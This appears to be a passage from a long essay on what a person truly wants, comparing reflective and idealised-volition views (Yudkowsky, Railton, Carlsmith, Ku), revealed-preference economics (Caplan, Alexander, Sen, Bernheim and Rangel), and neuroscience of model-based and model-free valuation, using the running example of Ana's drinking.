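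The result also depends on which part of Fred answers the first question. If all his motives counted in proportion to their strength, his hatred could count in favor of its own inclusion and prevail by 9 to 4. Yudkowsky's verdict follows only if Fred answers from his view of the kind of person he wants to be. The rule thus gives Fred's reflective self a veto over his other parts, much as Frankfurt gave authority to second-order volitions.

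But the veto belongs to Fred's standards as they would develop with more knowledge and thought, not to whatever he consciously thinks at the moment. He has consciously decided to kill Steve and can defend the decision, yet Yudkowsky's procedure overrules him. This helps with a case that is awkward for the reflective view. Suppose a man raised in a strict community is ashamed of his attraction to other men and wishes it gone. On the reflective view, his present wish excludes the attraction. On Yudkowsky's, the wish counts only if he would still have it with more knowledge, and he might not. But the procedure is circular. To find out which desires the man would want included if he knew more, the AI must simulate him with more knowledge, and to do that it must already have decided whether to simulate him with the shame or without it.

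### What Yudkowsky revised

Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete while still finishing it. He had confused using extrapolated volition as a first procedure for finding out what people would want an AI to do with using it as a permanent system for people to live under. He decided that his rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it acts belonged mostly to the second use. Those rules included a useful caution that a distant future self's "don't" should count for more than its "do". If Ana's very distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons she cannot grasp, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill her life with them. He did not change his treatment of Fred or the rule about included desires.

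Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, has a slightly different version of the single-person theory. Its page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater reflectivity, which means better self-knowledge and to some degree more self-control. Becoming the person one wishes one were is no longer a separate item. But more self-control for Fred presumably means more control over his hatred. The page notes that this raises further questions about which parts of the self should control which others, for which the 2004 rule had an answer.

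A companion page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still presents the proposal as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that people could align perfectly. It advises against the proposal for a first attempt, partly because even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. Yudkowsky's 2023 addition covers only how to bargain between different people's wishes.

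### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had defended similar views long before 2004, mostly as theories of what is good for a person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two experiences is the one preferred by people who know both. Richard Brandt's 1979 version relies on the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis wrote in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that values are what people would value if they imagined them as fully as possible.

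In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Railton separates the two because they have different needs. A fully informed Ana has no use for a leaflet about alcohol, since she already knows everything in it, but she might still want the actual Ana to read it. Philosophers call such accounts ideal-adviser theories.

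On these philosophers' theories, the adviser's wishes make something good for Ana, rather than just being good evidence of what is good for her. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains the problem this creates by comparing people with an imaginary robot that has the goal "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the slot still held the same goal. Humans have no such slot, and the theories define Ana's values as whatever idealising her produces, so nobody can check whether the process has preserved her values or replaced them.

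### Different orders of learning

To compare all of Ana's possible lives, an adviser needs to know what each would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have all this knowledge at once, and Connie Rosati raised a similar objection the following year. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Some knowledge therefore depends on not yet having other knowledge, so the order in which an adviser acquires it matters.

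The order of a person's experiences may also affect what the adviser ends up valuing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it he would call this brainwashing, but afterwards he would say that the novel had opened his eyes. His final values might depend on whether he read it before or after forming close friendships, even if he had all the same experiences by the end.

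One reply is that the theory can tolerate some disagreement among Ana's possible selves. This is better than replying that their differences may disappear with enough reflection, which is a hope about human psychology and not an argument. Carlsmith grants that hardly any of his own idealised selves would want to spend their resources eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, however much they differ about other things. Yudkowsky similarly says, in a remark on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and keep options open where the volition could settle in several places.

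Arbital's pages take the same approach to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, or measure which one gives the most enjoyment. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that these preferences are circular. If that answer varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, the helper should fall back on one of the other methods. This is sensible advice, but it means the idealised view sometimes has to rely on theories based on choice or enjoyment.

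### Advice from a stranger

A person with full information would need a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself, called "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. He hesitantly compares the result to happiness and says the patterns are probably not conscious. The actual Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien with human ancestry.

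The simplest form of this worry is that advice must be alien to a person if it does not match what she wants now. Sobel has a good answer. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may not want it, but it suits her if she would love it once she tasted it. People ask locals about restaurants for the same reason. But the person who tastes the ice cream can recognise for herself that she likes it, while Carlsmith cannot recognise anything in galaxy Joe's patterns of light, even with a longer explanation.

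A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests extrapolating in small steps, so that each version of a person approves the next. This makes it easier to notice a change the person would reject, though many small steps could still produce someone very different. Carlsmith thinks the suggestion is reasonable, but he puts more trust in an imagined "ghost" that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience but is not much cleverer than he is. Yudkowsky is even more cautious about ordinary life, where he thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should treat his answer as final. By this standard, a friend could give Fred box B, but could not claim to follow Fred's volition about Steve over his protests, though there are other good reasons to stop him.

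### Why idealised wishes should have authority

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine value should correct the desires first. In his analogy, as Sobel sets it out, it makes sense to replace a watch's battery before relying on it, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in improving it. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear what improving those desires could mean. Enoch argues that there is a clear reason to hold a theory based on actual desires, but it gives wrong answers. A theory based on idealised desires gives better answers, but its defenders can usually justify the idealising only by assuming values that exist independently of desire. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to revise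 the ordinary concept of value.

Sobel replies that idealising does aim at independent facts, but that these are facts about what the options are like. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order. They can design this test without any view about which flavour ought to win. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. This is a convincing reason to give Fred box B and to correct Ana's belief about her heart.

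Sobel's argument does not justify leaving out Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred could have a perfect forecast of the killing and still want it, because his hatred is not a mistaken belief about what the killing would be like. Carlsmith makes a similar point about eight cases that make idealisation attractive. Only one involves a straightforward factual mistake, in which a man cares for a robot dog because he thinks it is conscious. In most of the others, idealising means siding with one part of the person against another. Harriet, for example, wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, and Carlsmith asks why her second desire should override the first. Dorsey has argued more generally that critics and defenders of idealisation overlook how different its roles can be. Supplying facts and choosing between parts of a person are two such roles, and Sobel's argument supports only the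 first.

Ana's present attitudes may also conflict about how to idealise her, and if they had the final word, she could never be wrong about it. Her idealised attitudes cannot decide either, because finding them would already require a procedure. A procedure is also not justified just because the person it produces approves of it. Someone who brainwashed Ana into wanting only paperclips could easily make her grateful for the brainwashing.

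Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers whom a person can choose to follow or ignore, and that deciding whom to follow is partly a way of creating oneself. If he is right, an assistant should treat an estimate of what Ana would want as a suggestion to discuss with her, not as a command from her truer self. Good predictions of what Ana would regret would still give the idealised view considerable practical value, even if they do not define what she wants.

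### Ku's formal version

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, June Ku introduced MetaEthical.AI, an attempt to state the idealised view precisely enough to write it as a computer program. Ku makes two very large assumptions, that computing power is unlimited and that the program starts with a full account of physical cause and effect in the world and inside every adult's brain. The program then has to work out a person's beliefs and values from that physical account.

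It does this by searching for a *decision algorithm*, a set of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing that the brain can be said to carry out. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm that gives the same result by two routes. One can let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and let the algorithm run. In symbols,

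f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

where b is a brain state, T is the brain's physical change from one state to the next, f is the translation and D is a step of the algorithm. A pocket calculator meets a similar condition, because letting the circuits run and reading the display gives the same number as reading the inputs and doing the sum.

Many algorithms could meet this condition, so Ku adds further criteria. The best algorithm should describe the brain's causal behaviour briefly, which rules out a mere list of everything the brain does, and explain as much as possible. It should also be charitable, meaning that it attributes to the person coherent beliefs and choices that serve their goals. These goals include *higher-order* ones about what to value or how to decide. Ana's purchase of the blocker, for example, would look senseless under an algorithm that gave her only a liking for wine.

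The second stage works out Ana's *rational utility function*, the scoring of outcomes that her own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value. Ku first hoped to extract Ana's standards for such decisions and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The program instead simulates every way Ana might continue and combines the resulting values. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that do well by her higher-order standards, and that preserve what Ku calls *agential identity*, meaning that her values have not changed for unrelated reasons.

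We can multiply the three weights in a simplified example with invented numbers. In one continuation, Ana thinks hard about her life and decides to abstain. This has a likelihood of 0.3 and scores 0.9 on both her standards and her identity, for a combined weight of 0.243. In another, she drifts into drinking every night and stops minding. This has a likelihood of 0.6 but scores 0.2 on her standards and 0.5 on identity, for a combined weight of 0.06. If these were the only two continuations, abstaining would get about 80% of the total weight, although Ana is twice as likely to end up drinking. The resigned Ana, who caused trouble for some versions of the reflective view, therefore has little influence here.

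Ku wrote the program in a language based on set theory. Around 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, since ordinary machines cannot run code meant for an infinitely powerful computer. Ku knew of only one step that is uncomputable in principle, finding the shortest possible description of the brain's behaviour, and proposed to approximate it. A reader found that the method ranked outcomes without measuring the gaps between them, so it could not compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to change it.

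Even with unlimited computing power, the program has to favour one part of Ana over others. Ku counts a change in her values as a distortion if it comes from anything other than satisfying her higher-order standards. Ku's likely examples are noise, biases and mere associations. The craving the shop sets off would presumably be one of these. When a questioner objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste", Ku repeated the definition. That definition gives the higher-order part of her mind the same kind of veto that Fred's ideals had over his hatred.

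Ku leaves open what a person's higher-order standards are, but suspects they amount to bringing one's judgments and principles into balance. The program would follow whatever standards it found, so if Fred's highest standard were loyalty to his hatreds, his rational utility function could favour killing Steve.

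## The choices that govern speech and action

On both the reflective and idealised views, Ana's standards can overrule some of her desires, but neither view easily explains where the standards get that authority. On a choice-based theory, Ana prefers whatever she finally chooses, after her standards, cravings and fears have all had their effect. This theory avoids the difficulty because it does not rank the parts of her mind.

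### Samuelson and the weak axiom

Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) describes the method: an economist treats a person as a black box, records the available options and the one the person chose, and then looks for a utility function that connects the two.

Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent. Under Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. (This version assumes one pick each time and no ties.) Suppose a restaurant offers Ana wine or juice, and she takes juice. The next day it offers wine, juice or beer, and she takes wine. Juice ranks above wine in her first choice but below it in her second, so no single ranking fits both. If she had taken beer on the second day, her choices would have been consistent, with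 beer first, juice second and wine last.

Ana's choices over the 30 evenings also violate the axiom, because she sometimes drank and sometimes abstained when both options were available. An economist could remove the violation by describing the options in more detail, so that a drink after passing the shop and a drink after walking home another way count as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a situation goes into the description of an option, each option is available only once, and a person's past choices give no guidance about any new one.

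### The appeal of choice

Other people can observe Ana's choices without trusting her reports or simulating a wiser version of her. Choices are also hard to fake. Ana can say that she wants to stop drinking without giving anything up, but she gave up a drink on each of her ten sober evenings, and on the other 20 she accepted the expense and the next morning's headache.

A choice also takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that any such factor can influence what a person chooses, so preferences that determine choices must reflect them all. When Ana reaches for the bottle or leaves it, she has already weighed her health, the taste, her resolution and her sister's opinion against one another. A theorist who then gives some of these more weight replaces her weighing with his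 own.

This argument is strongest if choices matter in their own right. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the idea that choices reveal a person's true objectives from the idea that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices. They use the second idea to measure welfare, so they don't need to find a hidden preference behind each choice. If we apply that idea to what Ana wants, there is no further fact about her preferences for her choices to match or fail to match.

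### Caplan on self-control

The economist Bryan Caplan uses revealed preference to explain away cases like Ana's. On the economics website Econlib in 2007, he argued that much, and perhaps most, talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because of his drinking and sincerely prefers alcohol to them. People will pity the man if he says he was a fool but be horrified if he admits his preference. He can go on drinking either way, so he says he was a fool.

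Caplan saw a test of this idea in stickK, a company whose founders at Yale planned to let people stake money on reaching their goals. He predicted that it would remain a niche business because most people who say they want to change do not. Seven years later, Econlib (2014) reported that the site had about $17 million at stake and took credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, roughly a year's worth for 340 pack-a-day smokers. Caplan judged it a failure by national standards.

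Weak demand is not very good evidence, though. A reader of the 2007 post pointed out that such a contract only adds a penalty, so someone who doubts that a bigger incentive will work has good reason not to risk the money. In any case, Caplan advises telling people who say they want to change to put their money where their mouth is, and by that standard the 40 dollars Ana paid for help count in her favour.

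In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) gives the idea a theoretical basis, drawing on Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth, and on the economist's distinction between constraints and preferences. Flu constrains what a person can do, but alcoholism, Caplan argues, is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. For unclear cases he proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test", which asks whether incentives alone can change the behaviour. A gun will not make a paralysed man walk, but if it makes an alcoholic stop drinking, he was able to stop all along. Caplan adds that much milder incentives often work, since many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will abstain for a moderate payment.

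Ana would certainly put down her glass at gunpoint. This shows that she can abstain, as her ten sober evenings already had. She may still have an inner conflict, because people can be conflicted about things they are able to do. Caplan allows that a model with multiple selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit. His main target is the heavy user who only wants to be left alone, and Ana is not much like that.

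### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander once found Caplan's theory plausible, but came to think that it makes no factual claim of its own. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), he compares two theories of a man who says he wants to stop drinking but keeps drinking. On the "naive" theory, the man really wants to stop, but his unconscious mind hijacks his actions. On the "cynical" theory, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts and makes him believe otherwise. On both theories, the conscious mind determines what he says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. The theories differ only in which preference counts as real.

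Alexander reaches this conclusion by ruling out deliberate lying. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and he observes that dieters do not start eating cupcakes as soon as they are alone. If people say what others approve of, they usually believe it too. Whether someone is lying is a factual question, and the answer can differ from person to person. Caplan's drunk may be a liar, in which case he would never secretly buy a delivery blocker. But if Ana bought hers without telling anyone, lying is a poor explanation, and the remaining dispute is about the word "real".

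Alexander also answers the argument from stickK. The same balance of power within the mind that keeps a man drinking may keep him from signing a contract to stop, so his failure to sign is no new evidence of which side is really him. Alexander takes the naive side because conscious minds can be rational, respond to morality and have experiences. An economist who wants to predict sales has equally good reason to take the cynical side.

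### The objection from obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands 50 times a day while thinking it pointless. Most could stop at gunpoint, so the washing counts as a preference under Caplan's test. A reader of Alexander's 2009 post objected that someone with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint, yet nobody would conclude that they merely prefer the ground floor.

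Another reader defended Caplan's position without sharing it, suggesting that the person might want unusual certainty and need odds of a million to one that their hands are clean, where most people are content with a hundred to one. This fits some cases of checking and washing, but it fits badly when someone must lock a door exactly nine times and would be upset by eleven. One reader with the disorder described having to touch a red dish when leaving the house, from a nagging fear that a parent would otherwise die, while knowing that the dish made no difference.

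A defender of revealed preference can still say that these people prefer relief from anxiety to the time they lose. But one can find a preference like this to explain almost any behaviour. One of Alexander's readers remarked that we could say a willow prefers leaning with the wind.

Physical illness raises a similar problem. In 2015 Alexander argued that flu can keep a person in bed and away from work just as depression does. Caplan replied, in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, that physical illness often changes both constraints and preferences. With flu, he can lift less weight and also feels less like lifting. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answered that people dread flu because of the exhaustion and the wish to stay in bed, which Caplan's test counts as preferences, and not because they can lift less. When Alexander had shingles, he scratched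 himself constantly but would have stopped at gunpoint, so by Caplan's test the virus gave him a new preference for scratching.

Like Frankfurt, Alexander separates the desires a person endorses, which he calls "goals", from those the person would rather not have, which he calls "urges". He imagines a machine that gives Caplan an almost irresistible urge to slap his own face. Caplan would slap himself all day, but he would also want to find and destroy the machine.

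The example refutes anyone who infers Caplan's preferences from the slapping alone. It is a weaker objection to a theory that counts all his choices, because looking for the machine and paying for treatment are choices too. But those choices conflict with the slapping, which is a problem for such a theory.

In Alexander's account, the strongest desire determines the final choice. His example is an alcoholic whose desire to stay sober for his family has strength 100, while his desire to drink has strength 200. Medication, a support group, therapy, a threat from his boss, a money deposit and a book on self-control change these to 190 for sobriety and 180 for drinking, so he stays sober. Then a friend dies, he stops going to the group, the strengths become 170 and 200, and he drinks again. His final choice has reversed twice, though he has wanted the same thing for his family throughout. The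 choice also does not show how close the two strengths were, since he would stay sober at 190 against 180 just as he would with a gun to his head.

### Reflexes, slips and compulsions

A careful version of the theory counts only voluntary acts. If Ana jerks her hand away from a hot pan, she has not chosen anything. She also does not choose her heart rate, which Caplan says people can control only within limits.

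Slips need different treatment because the person makes a real choice but is mistaken about what they are doing. If Ana pours wine in the dark, thinking it is juice, she has chosen to pour juice. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers that they prefer being hit. They chose to cross an empty road, although that option wasn't available.

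Coughing and scratching are harder to classify, since people can hold them back for a while. Compulsive washing is usually voluntary by any ordinary standard, because the person decides to go to the sink, turns on the tap and could describe what they are doing. Restricting the theory to voluntary acts therefore excludes reflexes but doesn't answer the objection from compulsion. Most of Ana's evenings also still fall under the theory, unless she sometimes finds a full glass in her hand without having decided to pour it.

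### Speech as a choice

Speaking is also a voluntary act. When Ana says in the morning that she wants to stop drinking, she could have said the opposite or kept quiet. Her wish to be honest, her sister's presence and her idea of herself may all affect that choice, just as her craving and her plans for the next day affect whether she drinks. Both what she says and whether she drinks are final choices, made at different times and from different options.

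If so, Alexander's division of labour, in which the conscious mind speaks and the unconscious mind acts, is too simple. Ana is conscious of pouring a drink, and she may be unaware of why she makes her vow. Her words pass through the same selection as everything else she does, so they don't come directly from her deliberative self.

Strict revealed preference theory has a more radical implication. Špecián considers dinner guests who say they want to stop eating cashews but keep eating them. Under this theory, talk that requires no sacrifice reveals only that they prefer "eating cashews while complaining about it" to, say, eating cashews while discussing the weather. Ana's vows would then reveal that she prefers vowing to staying silent. They would not conflict with her drinking, since a person can consistently rank a day with both a vow and a drink above all others.

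What people say can be evidence for its content even though speaking is a voluntary act. A railway clerk chooses to say that the train leaves at nine, and passengers still learn when it leaves. When Ana makes a vow, it has content that can be true or false, and someone who records only that she made it loses that content. Because speech is chosen, its value as evidence depends on why the speaker chose it. The same holds for other acts, since a guest may refuse wine only to impress the host.

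### Sen's criticisms

The economist Amartya Sen attacked the whole approach in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Špecián counts the essay among the formidable objections that did little to change economic practice. Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and is indignant when his friend takes the large apple. The friend asks which one he would have taken, and he says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" says his friend. "That's the one you've got!" The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, so a record of his choices would have hidden that he wanted the large one.

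Sen calls the general phenomenon *commitment*, which means choosing something one believes to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. He distinguishes it from sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes one feel worse. If Ana abstains because her sister's distress at her drinking makes Ana miserable too, she acts from sympathy. If she would enjoy the evening more with wine but abstains because she thinks she owes it to her sister, she acts from commitment. Sen objected that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He suggested that people can also rank possible rankings, as smokers do when they wish they enjoyed smoking less.

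In later work Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing their purpose. A guest who never takes the last apple in a bowl will take nothing when there is one apple, but will take one when there are two. He has picked nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which violates the weak axiom, even though he followed the same rule both times.

A defender of the choice theory can accept much of this. If preference means whatever settles choice, then it includes politeness and duty, and the boy did, all things considered, prefer to take the small apple. This reply works, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that choices show what attracts or benefits people. The defender also needs the boy's reasons to say what he was choosing between, and a strict observer of behaviour has no access to them.

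### Bernheim and Rangel's repair

Bernheim and Rangel try to keep choice as the standard while admitting that people choose inconsistently. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant, such as when the person chooses or how someone presents the options. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Where choices conflict, the rule leaves the options unranked.

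An experiment that Infante and colleagues describe can illustrate the rule. Students who already owned a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Suppose one student had both valuations. Whether or not she already owned the mug, she would take $8 over it and would take it over $2, so the rule ranks the mug below $8 and above $2. At $5, her choice depends on whether she already owns the mug, so the rule ranks neither option higher.

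Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking contains no cycles, however erratic the choices, as long as the data cover every finite set of options. They also prove that any ranking that makes finer distinctions will sometimes contradict a choice the person made.

The rule ranks neither drinking nor abstaining above the other for Ana, because she drank on 20 evenings when she could have abstained and abstained on ten when she could have drunk. Frequency makes no difference, so a split of 29 evenings to one would give the same result. Even if she had drunk on all 30, buying the app would count as choosing sober evenings in advance, which would block a verdict in favour of drinking. The rule gives a verdict only on her vows. It ranks vowing above silence, because she could have stayed silent on any of the 30 mornings and never did.

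Bernheim and Rangel reject using the app to break the tie, even though Ana seems to use it to choose between her own future choices. She bought it at a distance from the drink, and the dispute is over whether choices made at a distance or in the moment are the better guide. Some people trust the distant choice because temptation has not affected it, while others trust the choice in the moment because only then does a person fully appreciate the reward. Another choice made at a distance can't settle this, and appealing to still higher choices leads to a regress like the one that troubled Frankfurt.

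Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses one thing when she hears the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the planner should trust the first choice. They argue that addiction can have a similar effect, because repeated use makes the brain misjudge rewards in the presence of cues associated with the substance. If Ana drinks only after passing the shop, the planner discards all 20 evenings on which she drank and ranks abstaining above drinking. If she also drank once on an evening when she took another route, the planner could no longer rank the two.

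The case for discarding Ana's choices on those evenings therefore depends on whether a craving is more like a dark room or hunger. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a condition that changes what is good for a person, so they do not discard hungry people's choices. If the shop makes Ana overestimate how much she will enjoy the wine, her low pleasure rating supports discarding her choices on those evenings. If it only makes her want wine more, discarding them overrules her.

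### Sugden and the inner rational agent

Many economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", describe bad decisions as decisions people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues, including Robert Sugden, call this approach preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as an inner rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. Economists who take this approach explain the distortions psychologically, but they do not explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

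In one of their examples, a field experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but this does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

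Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They give him a double called SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control but the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his reasoning may still not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment. If he then takes whichever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, he makes no error. He could adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but he would be inventing it rather than discovering a preference Joe already had.

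Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification needs no inner agent because it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This is a fair answer where those attitudes favour one way of removing a conflict. Joe has no such attitudes about cake, but Ana has made a vow and bought an app. Infante and colleagues also concede that a two-system model may reasonably represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Their objection is therefore weaker against the claim that Ana really wants to stop than against claims about what Joe really wants for lunch. Even so, *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* questions whether a far-sighted "Planner" within a person keeps its authority when that person consciously decides to ignore it, as Ana may do at eight in the evening.

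Sugden proposes that we stop looking for preferences behind inconsistent choices and instead value people's opportunity to choose. An assistant following this proposal would sell Ana wine when she asked for it and give her a delivery blocker when she asked for that. But the blocker is meant to take away an opportunity. If the assistant always follows her latest choice, it will switch the blocker off at seven, and she will have wasted her 40 dollars. If it keeps the blocker on, it gives her morning choice priority over her evening one, which her choices alone do not justify.

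## The brain's several systems for assigning value

Many neuroscientists think that the brain has several ways of assigning value to an action, that these can disagree, and that all of them influence what a person does. If so, Ana's morning and evening choices may conflict because several processes, each fairly orderly by itself, share control of her behaviour.

A theory that identifies her preferences with the values these processes assign could explain her inconsistency, which theories based on choice only describe. It would also give abstaining a value on the evenings when she drinks, and it would not rely on what she says. But it requires that researchers can tell the processes apart and have some way to derive one preference from several values.

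### Three kinds of control

Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, described three systems in a 2011 chapter that Luke Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*. The *model-based* system uses knowledge of how the world works to predict each action's outcome, then evaluates it. The *model-free* system keeps a running estimate of how well each action has turned out before, and favours actions with high estimates. The *Pavlovian* system produces automatic responses, mainly approaching things associated with reward and withdrawing from things associated with harm.

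Dayan illustrates the difference with an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese. Someone then poisons the cheese. If the animal discovers this away from the lever, its model-based system can work out that pressing now leads to something bad. Its model-free system has stored only that pressing is good, not that it delivers cheese, so it continues to favour pressing.

The arithmetic shows why. For an action that leads straight to a reward, the usual model-free rule is

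Q(new) = Q(old) + α · (r − Q(old))

where Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. (*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a more general version for sequences of actions.) Suppose the stored value of pressing is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.5, and eating poisoned cheese is worth −1. News of the poison changes nothing in the formula, because r comes only from pressing. The animal presses, eats the cheese, and only then does the value fall, to 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1.8) = −0.1.

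Pavlovian responses can be even less flexible. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, food moved away when chicks approached it and came closer when they retreated. The chicks kept running towards the food.

Planning everything would take far too much computation, so brains also have methods that need less. All three systems could be at work in Ana. She may reach for a glass at eight because she has done so for years, and the shop window may attract her before she has thought about it. Buying the delivery blocker required her to forecast her own evenings, so that choice looks model-based.

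### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 adults play a gambling game in a brain scanner to separate planning from simple reinforcement. In each of 201 rounds, the player first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. Character A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own probability of paying out. These probabilities drifted between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning, but the links between the characters and the screens never changed.

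Rounds with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Model-free learning makes her more likely to pick A again, because A came before a win. A player who plans should instead switch to B, because the blue screen is now more attractive and B usually leads to it.

Daw and colleagues assumed that players might do both, and valued each character by a weighted average:

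Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The weight w ranges from 0, for a player who only repeats choices that were rewarded, to 1, for a player who only plans. In an invented example, both characters and both screens start with a value of 0.50, and the win raises the blue screen to 0.60. Planning then values A at 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53, and B at 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57. Model-free learning raises A to 0.60 and leaves B at 0.50. If w is 0.39, the combined values are about 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B, so the player will tend to repeat A. She would favour B only with w above about 0.71.

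The median player had a w of 0.39, and the middle half ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. A win made players more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. But the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Fourteen of the 17 players showed the effect of reward, and ten showed the effect of planning.

Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks the gap between the reward a person expects and the reward they get. Neuroscientists had assumed that this signal was purely model-free, but Daw and colleagues' brain scans showed that it reflected both model-free values and values computed by planning. It reflected planning more strongly in the players whose choices did too. They concluded that the brain may not contain a separate model-free learner. If the brain has already mixed the systems' values,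 it is harder to find a person's preferences by looking at one system alone.

### Later work on the task

The choices in the game are also open to other explanations. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that a model-free strategy can look like planning in some versions of the task. Planning can also be mistaken for model-free learning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare were using the task to study habits, and found that rewards had negative effects that neither kind of learning could explain. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* recounts how they decided that their participants had misunderstood the game, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave physical causes for the events in it. With the new instructions, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

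Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concluded that people mostly plan in this game, though often with a mistaken idea of how it works. For example, a player might pick A, win on the blue screen and wrongly infer that A now usually leads there. She will then pick A again because she plans to return to the blue screen, but an experimenter would record her choice as habit.

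Other experiments suggest that misunderstanding is only part of the explanation. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, confirmed that better instructions strengthen planning. But past rewards still had their own effect, which grew when conditions helped players link a particular response to a particular stimulus.

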